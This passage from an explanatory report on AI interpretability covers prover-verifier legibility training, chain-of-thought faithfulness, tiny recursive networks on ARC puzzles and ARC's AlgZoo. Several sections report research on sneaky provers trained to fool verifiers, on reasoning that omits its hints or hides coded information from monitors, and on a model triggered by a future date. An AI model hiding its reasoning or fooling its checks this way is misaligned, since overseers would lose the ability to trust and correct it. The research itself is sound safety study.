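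The lag also varies by skill. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that Pro matched the best closed models of the time on many reasoning measures, but on general knowledge it claims only that Pro beat earlier open models.

A short lag is weak evidence that capability needs little compute, because open developers also train very large models and can train them on the large amount of text from earlier models on the web.

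### The cost of keeping to one language

R1-Zero was good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read. It often switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages in V3's pretraining data. The reward depended on the final answer and the markers, so mixing languages did not lower it.

To make R1 more readable, DeepSeek selected correct solutions by R1-Zero, had people rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style, and used V3 to rewrite more in the same way. People checked the results. DeepSeek trained the pretrained model on several thousand of these examples before starting reinforcement learning, and then added another reward:

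language reward = words in the target language / all words in the reasoning

If the target language were English, reasoning with 800 English words out of 1,000 would earn a reward of 0.8. The training program added this reward to the one for a correct answer.

DeepSeek tested the language reward in an ablation on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training, whereas the reward kept it to one language throughout. The reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered coding scores slightly. So training for readability reduced performance only a little, at least for this weak form of readability. But R1 has almost 100 times as many parameters, and the effect could be different at that size.

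The scores of R1's intermediate versions are a rougher measure of how the whole effort to make its reasoning readable affected performance. After training on the rewritten examples, the model scored 59.0% on AIME, down from R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning brought the score back up to 74.0%, and the final R1 reached 79.8%. However, R1 scored lower than R1-Zero on a Chinese mathematics olympiad (78.8% against 88.1%) and on the science questions (71.5% against 75.8%). R1 was also trained heavily for general conversation, so readability may not be the reason for these lower scores.

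### Training a model to be easy to check

Reasoning in a single language can still be impossible to follow. Readers need to be able to tell whether a solution is right, and Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried to train for that more directly in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They used models from the GPT-4 family and grade-school mathematics problems with known answers.

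In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), researchers first rewarded a model only for correct answers. It became much more accurate, but its solutions got longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right. Human contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

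Their alternative was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. Each round had two phases:

1. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, from a mixture of right and wrong solutions by the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover learned by reinforcement learning to play two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earned a reward for correct solutions that the verifier rated highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earned one for incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly.

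The next verifier trained on the sneaky solutions, so a trick that worked in one round was less likely to work in the next. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution correctly calculated Shawna's age as 9 but then claimed that five times 9 was 36. A later one multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly to reach 75. The second mistake is harder to spot because the reader has to compare the working with the question.

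The verifier stands in for a human with limited time or ability. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a tiny verifier may be unable to check the work at all, and that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself.

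By the end, people could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as they could judge the original model's, and the prover was considerably more accurate. But its accuracy rose only half as much as that of a model rewarded for correctness alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives the accuracies as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the one trained only for correctness. This loss, which researchers call the legibility tax, is much larger than the one DeepSeek found when it kept its model to one language.

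Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the tax, because they had used the same text both to solve the problem and to explain the solution. They proposed letting one model solve the problem in any way and training a second to turn the result into a clear proof. Kim and Lee built such a system from small models. Their solver got 57.0% of the problems right on its own and 56.9% with a translator, while a model trained in roughly the original way got 22.3%.

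The tax almost disappeared, but Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They only observed that the text became shorter and more structured. They also acknowledge that their version of the original method didn't let the model reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. The second model also needs extra compute to train and run.

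### Why readable text is not a readable network

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when it ends with the same answer as the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. Such a translation can still describe a completely different route to the answer. That's fine for checking mathematics, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on where it came from. Kirchner and colleagues make the same distinction between legibility, which lets a reader check whether a solution is correct, and explainability, which means giving an account of how the model reached it. A model can have either one without the other.

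R1's written reasoning is closer to its computation than a translation would be, because the model reads its earlier tokens as it writes new ones, using the text as a kind of scratch paper. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a calculation with more steps than they can handle has to continue through the text. In those cases, the text must contain some of the intermediate results, though not necessarily in a form that people would recognise.

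But R1 performs about 74 billion operations to produce each token, and the reader sees only the token. DeepSeek's language reward changed what R1 wrote but did not assign a meaning to any part of the network. R1 is therefore still a black box by the definitions at the start of this report, and it produces a partial, unverified trace of its computation. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that the reasoning's humanlike style may lead users to trust it too much. For instance, R1 tends to write "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we", because DeepSeek chose examples in the first person.

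*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful to the model's computation. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. Writing may help the model compute even though the words don't describe the computation. Or the text may contain information in a hidden code.

Researchers can test for the first of these by adding a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the model's answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Anthropic's researchers ran this test on R1 in 2025 and found that its reasoning usually left the hint out. The test can catch an omission, but passing it doesn't prove that the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

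Kirchner and colleagues warn that rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks, as training for readability does, may teach a deceptive model to hide its aims. This is another reason they prefer to train a separate translator. When DeepSeek trained R1 to be helpful, it scored only the final summary to avoid interfering with the reasoning, but when it trained R1 to be harmless, it scored the reasoning too.

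Unfaithful reasoning can still be useful to someone watching for misbehaviour, as long as it shows signs of that misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues for measuring the two properties separately. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods, and Google DeepMind doesn't report such tests systematically in its safety reports. One outside team has evaluated 18 frontier models, so a common test across companies is at least feasible.

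## Tiny recursive networks on the ARC puzzles

R1 works through a hard problem by writing thousands of tokens. In 2025, two networks with a tiny fraction of its parameters outscored it on ARC, a set of visual puzzles, without writing out any reasoning. They run the same few layers repeatedly to improve an answer. According to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026), the first of these networks challenged the conventional view that reasoning requires massive scale. However, both networks trained on the examples in the puzzles they had to solve, and their training took more compute than their size suggests.

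### What an ARC puzzle asks

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, not how many it already has. Each puzzle usually shows three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow. The solver then gets a new grid and has two attempts to produce the right output.

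Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised solutions shouldn't help. The puzzles require no language or facts. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) explains that the puzzles assume only ideas that most children have by about age four, such as objects and simple arithmetic. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025 and combines several transformations in one puzzle. Each of its puzzles was solved by at least two members of the public without training. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, keeps some puzzles hidden so that developers can't train on them.

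### Refining an answer in a loop

R1 writes out its reasoning to get more steps of computation than one pass through its layers allows. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced HRM, which reuses its layers instead. HRM has 27 million parameters in two small networks, each with its own state, a set of vectors that it keeps updating. In each round, the "fast" network updates its state twice and the "slow" network updates its state once. After two rounds, the model produces an answer from the slow network's state, then starts another pass from the current states.

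Wang and colleagues based the two speeds on the brain. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, offers a simpler explanation: the slow state is the current answer, y, and the fast state is working memory, z. She found that one network with two layers could update both. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) has 7 million parameters and trains as follows:

1. The model converts the input grid into vectors, x, and starts with a standard y and z.
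2. The network updates z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z.
3. It updates y once, using y and z but not x.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 twice more, which makes 21 updates in all.
5. The training program converts y into a grid, compares it with the right answer and adjusts the parameters.
6. The model keeps its y and z and returns to step 2, for up to 16 passes.

With all 16 passes, the input goes through the equivalent of 2 × 21 × 16 = 672 layers. Because the training program checks the answer after every pass, the network learns to improve whatever answer it has so far. It also learns to predict whether that answer is already right, and when it predicts that it is, the program moves on to another example. This saves a lot of training time, since HRM averaged fewer than two passes per Sudoku puzzle. In tests, both models use all 16 passes.

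Working backwards through hundreds of layers would take too much memory, so training covers only the end of each pass. It works backwards through the last two of six updates in HRM and the last seven of 21 in TRM. When Jolicoeur-Martineau trained TRM with HRM's shorter method, its accuracy on difficult Sudoku puzzles fell from 87.4% to 56.5%.

Making the network larger also lowered accuracy, which fell to 79.5% with four layers and half as many updates of z. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples instead of learning a general method, because there were only 1,000 Sudoku puzzles to train on. Scaling laws for language models instead describe cases where developers can add data as the model grows.

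To get more training data from the few examples, both teams created up to 1,000 altered copies of each ARC puzzle by swapping colours and by rotating, flipping or shifting the grids, none of which changes the underlying rule. At test time, the model answers the altered copies too. A program then reverses the alterations in its answers and submits the most common ones.

### Scores and training compute

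The table gives the scores from *Less is More* as percentages. The ordinary transformer has the same number of parameters as HRM and was trained on the same data.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Hard Sudoku | Hard mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer, 27 million parameters | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| HRM, 27 million | 40.3 | 5.0 | 55.0 | 74.5 |
| TRM, 7 million | 44.6 | 7.8 | 74.7 | 85.3 |
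| TRM without attention, 5 to 19 million | 29.6 | 2.4 | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 15.8 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, high setting | 34.5 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.0 | 4.9 | not given | not given |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 66.7 | 16.0 | not given | not given |

TRM beat several leading language models on ARC, but Grok 4 was already well ahead of it. The Sudoku and maze results are less impressive than they look, because the small networks trained on 1,000 examples of the kind of puzzle they were tested on, while the language models had no such training. Conventional software also solves both tasks. Wang and colleagues used a Sudoku-solving program to measure how hard their puzzles were, by counting how often it had to guess and backtrack. The version of TRM that did best on Sudoku failed every maze.

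TRM's Sudoku training took less than 36 hours on one Nvidia L40S chip, and its maze training took less than a day on four. For ARC, Jolicoeur-Martineau used four of Nvidia's more powerful H100 chips for about three days, or about 288 chip-hours. DeepSeek needed 2.66 million chip-hours on similar hardware to pretrain V3, the model behind R1. TRM has about 1/96,000 as many parameters as R1, but its ARC training took about 1/9,000 as many chip-hours as V3's pretraining.

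The gap is smaller in compute because TRM uses the same parameters many times. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) notes that recursion lets a model reason more deeply without adding parameters, but each repetition still takes arithmetic. If the H100s had worked as fast as DeepSeek's chips, TRM's ARC training would have taken about 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP:

288 hours × 3,600 seconds × 3.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

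That is nearly three times what it takes to train a 1-billion-parameter language model on 20 billion tokens. The true figure may be lower, because small networks often leave chips partly idle. By this estimate, TRM's training still used far less compute than R1's.

### Where HRM's score came from

HRM attracted millions of views online, and ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a score of 32% on ARC-AGI-1, compared with the roughly 41% Wang and colleagues claimed on public puzzles. ARC Prize says some drop is normal because the two sets may differ in difficulty. It considers this drop on the high side, but adds that a badly overfitted model could have fallen to 10% or less. On ARC-AGI-2, the verified score was 2%, compared with a claimed 5%.

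ARC Prize then changed one part of HRM at a time. Replacing the two networks with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points, even though HRM used more compute. The brain-inspired design therefore contributed little to the score, and the repeated passes contributed much more. Going from one pass to two added 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled the score.

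Most of this benefit came during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher on a single pass than a model trained with only one. The altered copies were important too, although 300 per puzzle worked nearly as well as 1,000.

HRM trained on the example pairs from 960 puzzles, including the 400 it was later tested on. This was fair because the example pairs are part of each question and the model never saw the test answers. When ARC Prize removed the other 560 puzzles from the training data, HRM still scored 31%, about three-quarters of its original score. HRM was therefore mostly learning each test puzzle's rule from that puzzle's own examples, and learning little from other puzzles that it could reuse.

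Some of the 31% could still come from similarities among the 400 test puzzles. ARC Prize didn't have time to train a separate HRM for each puzzle, but guessed that doing so would give a score of about 21%. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, scores roughly the same by training from scratch on one puzzle at a time. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one gaming graphics chip.

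When HRM solves a puzzle, it gets only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, without the examples a person would look at. It must have learned during training which rule belongs to that identifier, so it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier it has never seen.

TRM has the same limitation. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct identifier with a blank or random one, and accuracy fell to zero. They also found that voting across 1,000 copies added about 11 points over a single attempt. These results don't invalidate the scores, since the puzzles require learning a rule from three examples. But TRM learns the rule through a long training run, whereas a language model such as R1 reads the examples in its prompt.

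### Cost per puzzle against general models

ARC Prize also replicated TRM and got 40% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.76 per puzzle and 6.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.10 per puzzle. Both scores are slightly below Jolicoeur-Martineau's own. Each training run took 20 to 30 hours on eight H100s. The next table compares the ARC-AGI-2 results with those of larger systems. The larger systems' 2025 figures come from ARC Prize (2025) and Chollet and colleagues, and the 2026 figure comes from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

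| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| HRM, 2025 | 2% | $1.68 |
| TRM, 2025 | 6.2% | $2.10 |
| NVARC, winner of the 2025 contest | 24% | $0.20 |
| Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 2025 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop by Poetiq, 2025 | 54% | about $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a refinement loop by Noemon, 2026 | 92.5% | $4 |

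By the end of 2025, a general model could score five times as high as TRM for less than half the price. A few months later, a system built on a general model passed 90%. Noemon reported that score itself, on public puzzles. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether the system's $4 cost is per puzzle, but it probably is, because $4 would be implausibly low for the whole test. The scores also come from different sets of puzzles, so small differences in the table mean little.

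The costs aren't fully comparable either. HRM's cost includes its training, which happens in the same run as the test. The price of using Gemini or Claude covers at most a small share of an enormous earlier training run. The general model is the better buy for someone with a few hundred ARC puzzles to solve, but only because its developer can spread the cost of training over millions of other uses.

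General models may also have an unfair advantage. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model referred to grid values by ARC's standard colours, such as green for 3, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor any colours. ARC Prize takes this as strong evidence that the model had seen a lot of ARC data in training. It believes this familiarity helps models on both versions of the test, but can't tell by how much. If so, part of the gap between general models and TRM comes from training on the same kind of puzzle rather than from better reasoning.

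Recursive networks have been useful as parts of larger systems. NVARC, the contest winner, combined TRM-based components with a model that kept training on the test puzzles, and used large amounts of artificial training data. ARC Prize doesn't report how much the TRM components contributed. The only TRM variant from 2026 on the leaderboard has a self-reported score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, no better than the original.

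### How much carries over to new tasks

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC. None of them can process language, so they can't be given a new task in words. They also give one fixed answer to each input, which suits puzzles with one solution but not tasks such as writing, where many answers are acceptable. The general models in the comparison can solve ARC puzzles and also program, translate and answer questions about chemistry. TRM's results therefore show that a network with one narrow skill can take much less compute than a general model that also has that skill, but they don't give a compute-equivalent gain for general capability.

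Some learning carries over between ARC puzzles. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) describes a TRM that first trained on 1,280 public puzzles for more than 700,000 steps, over two days on four H100s. After only 12,500 more steps on the contest's puzzles, it scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2. So a developer could do most of the training once and then adapt the network to new puzzles with far less training, as companies do with a pretrained language model, though the TRM's accuracy was very low.

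More repetition might also improve performance. Wang and colleagues found that giving HRM extra passes at test time improved its Sudoku results but hardly helped on ARC, where most solutions need only a few transformations. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) takes this idea much further, but uses the same four tests of Sudoku, mazes and ARC. Success on these tests would not show that repetition can replace a large model's broad knowledge.

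### What the loop computes

HRM improves its answer step by step, and a program can convert the current answer into a grid at any point. Wang and colleagues used these grids to follow its progress. On mazes, it seemed to try several paths at once and then drop the blocked ones. On Sudoku, it filled in cells and sometimes went back, as a person does after a wrong guess. On ARC, it changed the grid a little at a time. They acknowledge that the grids don't establish which algorithm the network uses.

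The working memory, z, is harder to interpret. Jolicoeur-Martineau tried converting it into a Sudoku grid too, but the result wasn't a solution. Researchers also disagree about why the model needs two states. In her Sudoku tests, keeping only one state reduced accuracy from 87.4% to 71.9%, which she attributes to the model having to store its answer and its reasoning in the same place. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) describes a rival explanation, that y helps by giving the network access to earlier steps. The model built on that idea replaces y with a shortcut that feeds information from the start of each pass into every update.

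*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) examines HRM's internals with several standard tools. Linear probes are simple formulas that try to predict a property of the puzzle from the network's state, and sparse autoencoders split the state into separate features. Both can show what information is present, but not whether the network uses it. To test this, researchers remove part of the state, or replace it with the same part from another run, and see how the answer changes. The study limits these experiments to Sudoku and mazes because ARC puzzles vary so much that the results would be hard to interpret.

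ARC Prize points out that the rule HRM applies to a puzzle remains implicit in its parameters, even when people can watch every refinement. A person who solves the same puzzle can usually state the rule in a sentence. TRM is small enough to avoid the practical obstacle of interpreting billions of parameters, but its training rewards only correct grids and doesn't favour rules that people could read. It is easier to test whether people can fully explain a network when the network is much smaller and trained on a task whose rules they already know.

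## AlgZoo: networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that resist explanation

TRM has far fewer parameters than a language model, but its 7 million are still too many for anyone to read one by one. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tries to predict AI systems' behavior from their internals, studies networks thousands of times smaller. (The center is also called ARC but is unrelated to the ARC puzzles.) In January 2026 it released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read one item at a time, as LSTMs do.

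Each network performs one simple task, but ARC's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest one its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding a network with 432 parameters and failed. Small networks are therefore not automatically interpretable, at least by ARC's unusually strict definition of understanding.

### Finding the second-largest number

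The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second largest. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the right answer is the third position. The network keeps a list of values, its hidden state, which starts at zero. With each new number, it updates the state:

new state = ReLU(W × old state + v × new number)

W is a table of parameters, v is a list of them, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the network reads the last number, a second table of parameters converts the state into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. A network with d values in its state and n numbers to read has d² + d + nd parameters. The results table gives the trained networks' accuracy on random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero, and the accuracy of networks that ARC's researchers wrote by hand after studying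 the trained ones.

| Parameters | Values in the state | Numbers to read | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of handmade network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% |

With only two numbers, the second largest is the smaller one. The handmade network finds it by subtraction. If it reads 3 and then 5, its state goes from (3, 0) to (2, 0), where the 2 is the second number minus the first. The final table gives the first position a score of 2 and the second −2, so the network correctly picks the first.

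The trained network does roughly the same thing with less tidy parameters. Each ReLU either passes a value on or blocks it, so the possible inputs divide into regions, and within each region the difference between the two scores follows a simple formula:

score difference = a × first number − b × second number

The inputs fall into six regions. In four of them, the relative sizes of a and b guarantee the right answer. The other two contain the inputs where the numbers are nearly equal, and there the network is always right only if a and b are the same. Because a and b differ by about 1 part in 2,048, the network is wrong on a small fraction of inputs. We can calculate this fraction geometrically as 1/(2π × 2,048), or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the error rate ARC measured.

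The 32-parameter network has more regions, and ARC doesn't think checking every region adequately explains it. ARC's researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, changes to the network or its input that leave the calculation almost the same, so that analyzing one region also covers its counterparts. They produced two estimates of the network's accuracy, which take different amounts of computation because they use different symmetries. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure of this than for the 10-parameter network.

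### Where the explanation stops

The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the 432-parameter network has too many to check one by one. ARC's researchers looked for neurons (single values in the state) with recognisable functions, and found five among the 16. The table shows what four of them would hold for the sequence 3, 5, 4 if they performed those functions exactly. "Largest" here means the largest number or zero, whichever is greater.

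| Neuron | What it holds | After 3 | After 5 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2's value | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7 | How far the latest number falls short of the largest so far | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | The same shortfall, ignoring the number just before the latest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the end, neuron 7 holds 1, so some earlier number is larger than 4. Neuron 6 holds 0, so no number except the 5 is larger than 4. So the 5 is the largest number and the 4 is the second largest. The fifth neuron, neuron 1, does not use the number two places before the latest.

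ARC's handmade network extends this idea by leaving out each of the ten numbers in turn. It needs 22 neurons, or 726 parameters by the formula above, about 1.7 times as many as the trained network. The trained network has too few neurons for this design, so it must do something more compact. Most of its other 11 neurons have many strong connections. ARC couldn't match most of the trained neurons to handmade ones, and it hadn't calculated the error from its approximations, which is larger for the more complex neurons.

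So in this one small example, the readable solution is more accurate than the trained one, though it takes more parameters. But people had to invent it by hand, and the history of Cyc suggests that approach won't work for broad knowledge.

### Explanation as prediction

ARC requires that an explanation predict how well the network performs. The usual way to measure accuracy is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and counting the right answers. A "mechanistic" estimate is instead deduced from the network's parameters, as in the sliver calculation. ARC compares the two methods at equal compute.

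Sampling is hard to beat. One run of the 432-parameter network takes about 6,000 operations, so 10,000 runs take about 60 million, a trivial amount for a laptop. The typical error of the result is

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 10,000) ≈ 0.002

or 0.2 percentage points. To match this, a mechanistic estimate would have to get equally close with no more than 60 million operations. One estimate could be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding random noise to the network's parameters and averaging the squared error over many altered versions.

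By this test, the explanation of the 10-parameter network easily beats sampling, which would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise. The explanation of the 32-parameter network roughly matches sampling. ARC has no competitive estimate for the 432-parameter network and says that producing one would be a major research breakthrough.

A network could pass the test without anyone understanding it. ARC's *Competing with sampling* allows the explanation to be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, provided an algorithm can use it to make good estimates.

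ARC's definition of full understanding is stricter still. ARC counts, in bits, the coincidences that an explanation relies on. A parameter's sign counts as one bit, because positive and negative were about equally likely beforehand. Agreement between two values to within 1 part in 2,048 counts as 11 bits. The explanation of the 10-parameter network uses 40 bits, with 14 for the signs and sizes of parameters, 4 for comparing a and b in four regions, and 22 for their near-equality in the other two. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total for its explanation is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the parameters. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets that condition. A list of every region in a much deeper network would not meet it, because the list would contain far more bits than the parameters do.

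### What readers found

Two readers posted attempts to explain the 432-parameter network in the online discussion of *AlgZoo*. One described four neurons with a formula that uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in those neurons' values. But the reader only partly understood how the parameters produce this behaviour, and hadn't yet worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

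The other reader, Martin Keane, went further and found that removing almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so the network seems to use all of them. As the network processes the sequence, its state moves along a spiral, and the angle encodes a position in the sequence. A correction about a quarter of the size helps the network distinguish the second-largest number from the largest.

Another participant asked Keane to turn this into an estimate of the network's accuracy by deducing the patterns from the parameters instead of observing them in runs. Keane replied with code that works out which neurons are active at each step and combines the steps into a single linear calculation for each pair of positions. He wasn't sure this was what the participant wanted. The discussion contains no accuracy estimate, so neither attempt met ARC's standard.

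Keane simplified the problem by setting every number except the largest two to zero, and the network is then right 100% of the time. Its real accuracy is 95.3%, so its mistakes must come from the effect of the other eight numbers, which the simplified analysis leaves out. A description can closely match a network's internal values without showing when the network fails.

### Random networks are easier than trained ones

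ARC has since met its standard for some much larger networks, but only untrained ones. In May 2026, ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* described a method for feed-forward networks with random parameters. The method carries a statistical summary of the values, including their averages and correlations, from one layer to the next, without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the FLOP.

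The method works because the values in a wide random network stay close to a bell curve. Training can produce specific, important departures from that curve that the method doesn't track. This somewhat supports the view that training makes networks hard to analyse. But AlgZoo's recurrent networks reuse the same parameters at every step, and ARC expects even random networks of that kind to be much harder to analyse.

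Depth is also a problem. In June 2026, ARC launched a public contest to find better methods for random networks. A contestant who writes as jamesrahenry reported in August that on networks with 32 layers, purely mathematical methods had lost to methods that used carefully chosen samples. One team calculated that a perfect version of the standard formula method would have placed only about fifth. These scores came from public test networks, before the results on hidden networks were available. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase uses wider, shallower networks and accepts entries until 17 October 2026.

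### A network that people did explain

The best-known success in explaining a whole network involves modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 9 + 7 = 4 on a 12-hour clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to do this. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes the network as a one-layer transformer that adds numbers on a clock of 113 hours.

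The network treats each number as an angle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps, where a and b are the two numbers and k is a frequency, the number of full turns that the angle makes as a number goes from 0 to 113:

1. For a few values of k, the network converts a into the cosine and sine of 2πka/113, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and feed-forward steps combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a + b)/113, using rules such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
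3. For each possible answer c, the network adds up cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over its frequencies. The correct c has the highest total.

The network needs no extra step to wrap 150 around to 37, because their angles differ by exactly k full turns and so have the same cosine and sine. It needs several frequencies because, with any single one, the right answer scores 1 and some wrong answer scores 0.998. Each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers, so only the right answer scores highly on all of them. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Nanda and colleagues' networks used between three and eight frequencies.

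Explaining how the network does this one sum took a good deal of work. The five researchers studied the parameters and the network's internal values, recognised the trigonometry, and tested their account by removing particular frequencies. Their explanation also accounted for a puzzling pattern in training, in which small networks on tasks like this often memorise their examples first and only much later begin to answer new questions correctly, apparently all at once. Nanda and colleagues found that the general method had been developing gradually, before training removed what the network had memorised.

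Later work found that changing the training settings produced networks that add in a different way, so such an explanation may not apply to every network that learns addition. Networks trained on modular multiplication looked much messier, because earlier analyses found that they used every frequency instead of a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traced this to the mathematics used to analyze them. On a clock with a prime number of hours, every number except zero is a power of one starting number, and multiplying two powers means adding their exponents. When the analysis used these exponents in place of the numbers themselves, it showed that the network was doing addition with only a few frequencies. The AlgZoo network may also look messy because nobody has found the right way to describe it, or it may have no simple description.

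The addition network is larger than the AlgZoo network that ARC failed to explain. Its table for the 113 numbers needs at least 113 × 6 = 678 entries to hold the cosine and sine for even three frequencies. But its explanation is not a clear success by ARC's test, because an estimate of accuracy adds little when anyone can run all 12,769 possible sums and get the exact figure.

### Whether the standard is too strict

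ARC released AlgZoo during a debate between researchers who want to understand networks fully and "pragmatic" ones who want explanations that are good enough to use. The pragmatic case is easy to make here, because sampling gives the accuracy of a 432-parameter network with almost no compute and no breakthrough is needed. Partial explanations are also useful, as the Golden Gate Bridge experiment showed. Nanda and colleagues' account of training was informative whether or not it could beat sampling.

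ARC's answer concerns failures that are too rare to turn up in samples. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Tests run before then might never trigger the bad behaviour, which would become common once the date arrived. Someone who understood the model's structure could do better. In an example from ARC, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs, but measuring each condition separately and multiplying the results takes about 3 million. Estimating average accuracy is useful practice for such problems because researchers can easily check the answer.

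This justifies research on the standard but doesn't mean every safe system must meet it. In the August 2026 essay *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director guesses there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods for keeping AI under control break down before AI is broadly superhuman. The director calls ARC's approach a backup plan for that case and gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time.

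ARC argues that large language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone hoping to fully understand such a model will practically have to understand these networks first. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a full explanation of a large model soon, but it is weaker against partial explanations. A large model might also do the same task in a way that is easier to understand, because it has room to keep different jobs separate. ARC's handmade network was easier to follow than the trained one partly because it had more neurons.

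AlgZoo also did not test whether training for interpretability helps, because ARC trained the networks in the ordinary way, with no reward for readable solutions. The five neurons that ARC's researchers could explain in the 432-parameter network had few strong connections. Weight-sparse training tries to give a whole network this property.

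## Risk scores and chess evaluation: small interpretable models against learned ones

ARC's handmade network found the second-largest number more accurately than the trained one did. Readable and learned models have been compared for longer, and with more at stake, in risk scoring and chess. A short formula often estimates the risk of a loan default, a death or a new crime as well as a complicated model does. Chess programs used a readable formula to judge positions, and they played much better once a small neural network replaced it.

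### How an additive model works

A risk score estimates the chance of an event from a short list of facts about a person. Many risk scores are additive models, which give each fact its own curve and add up the results:

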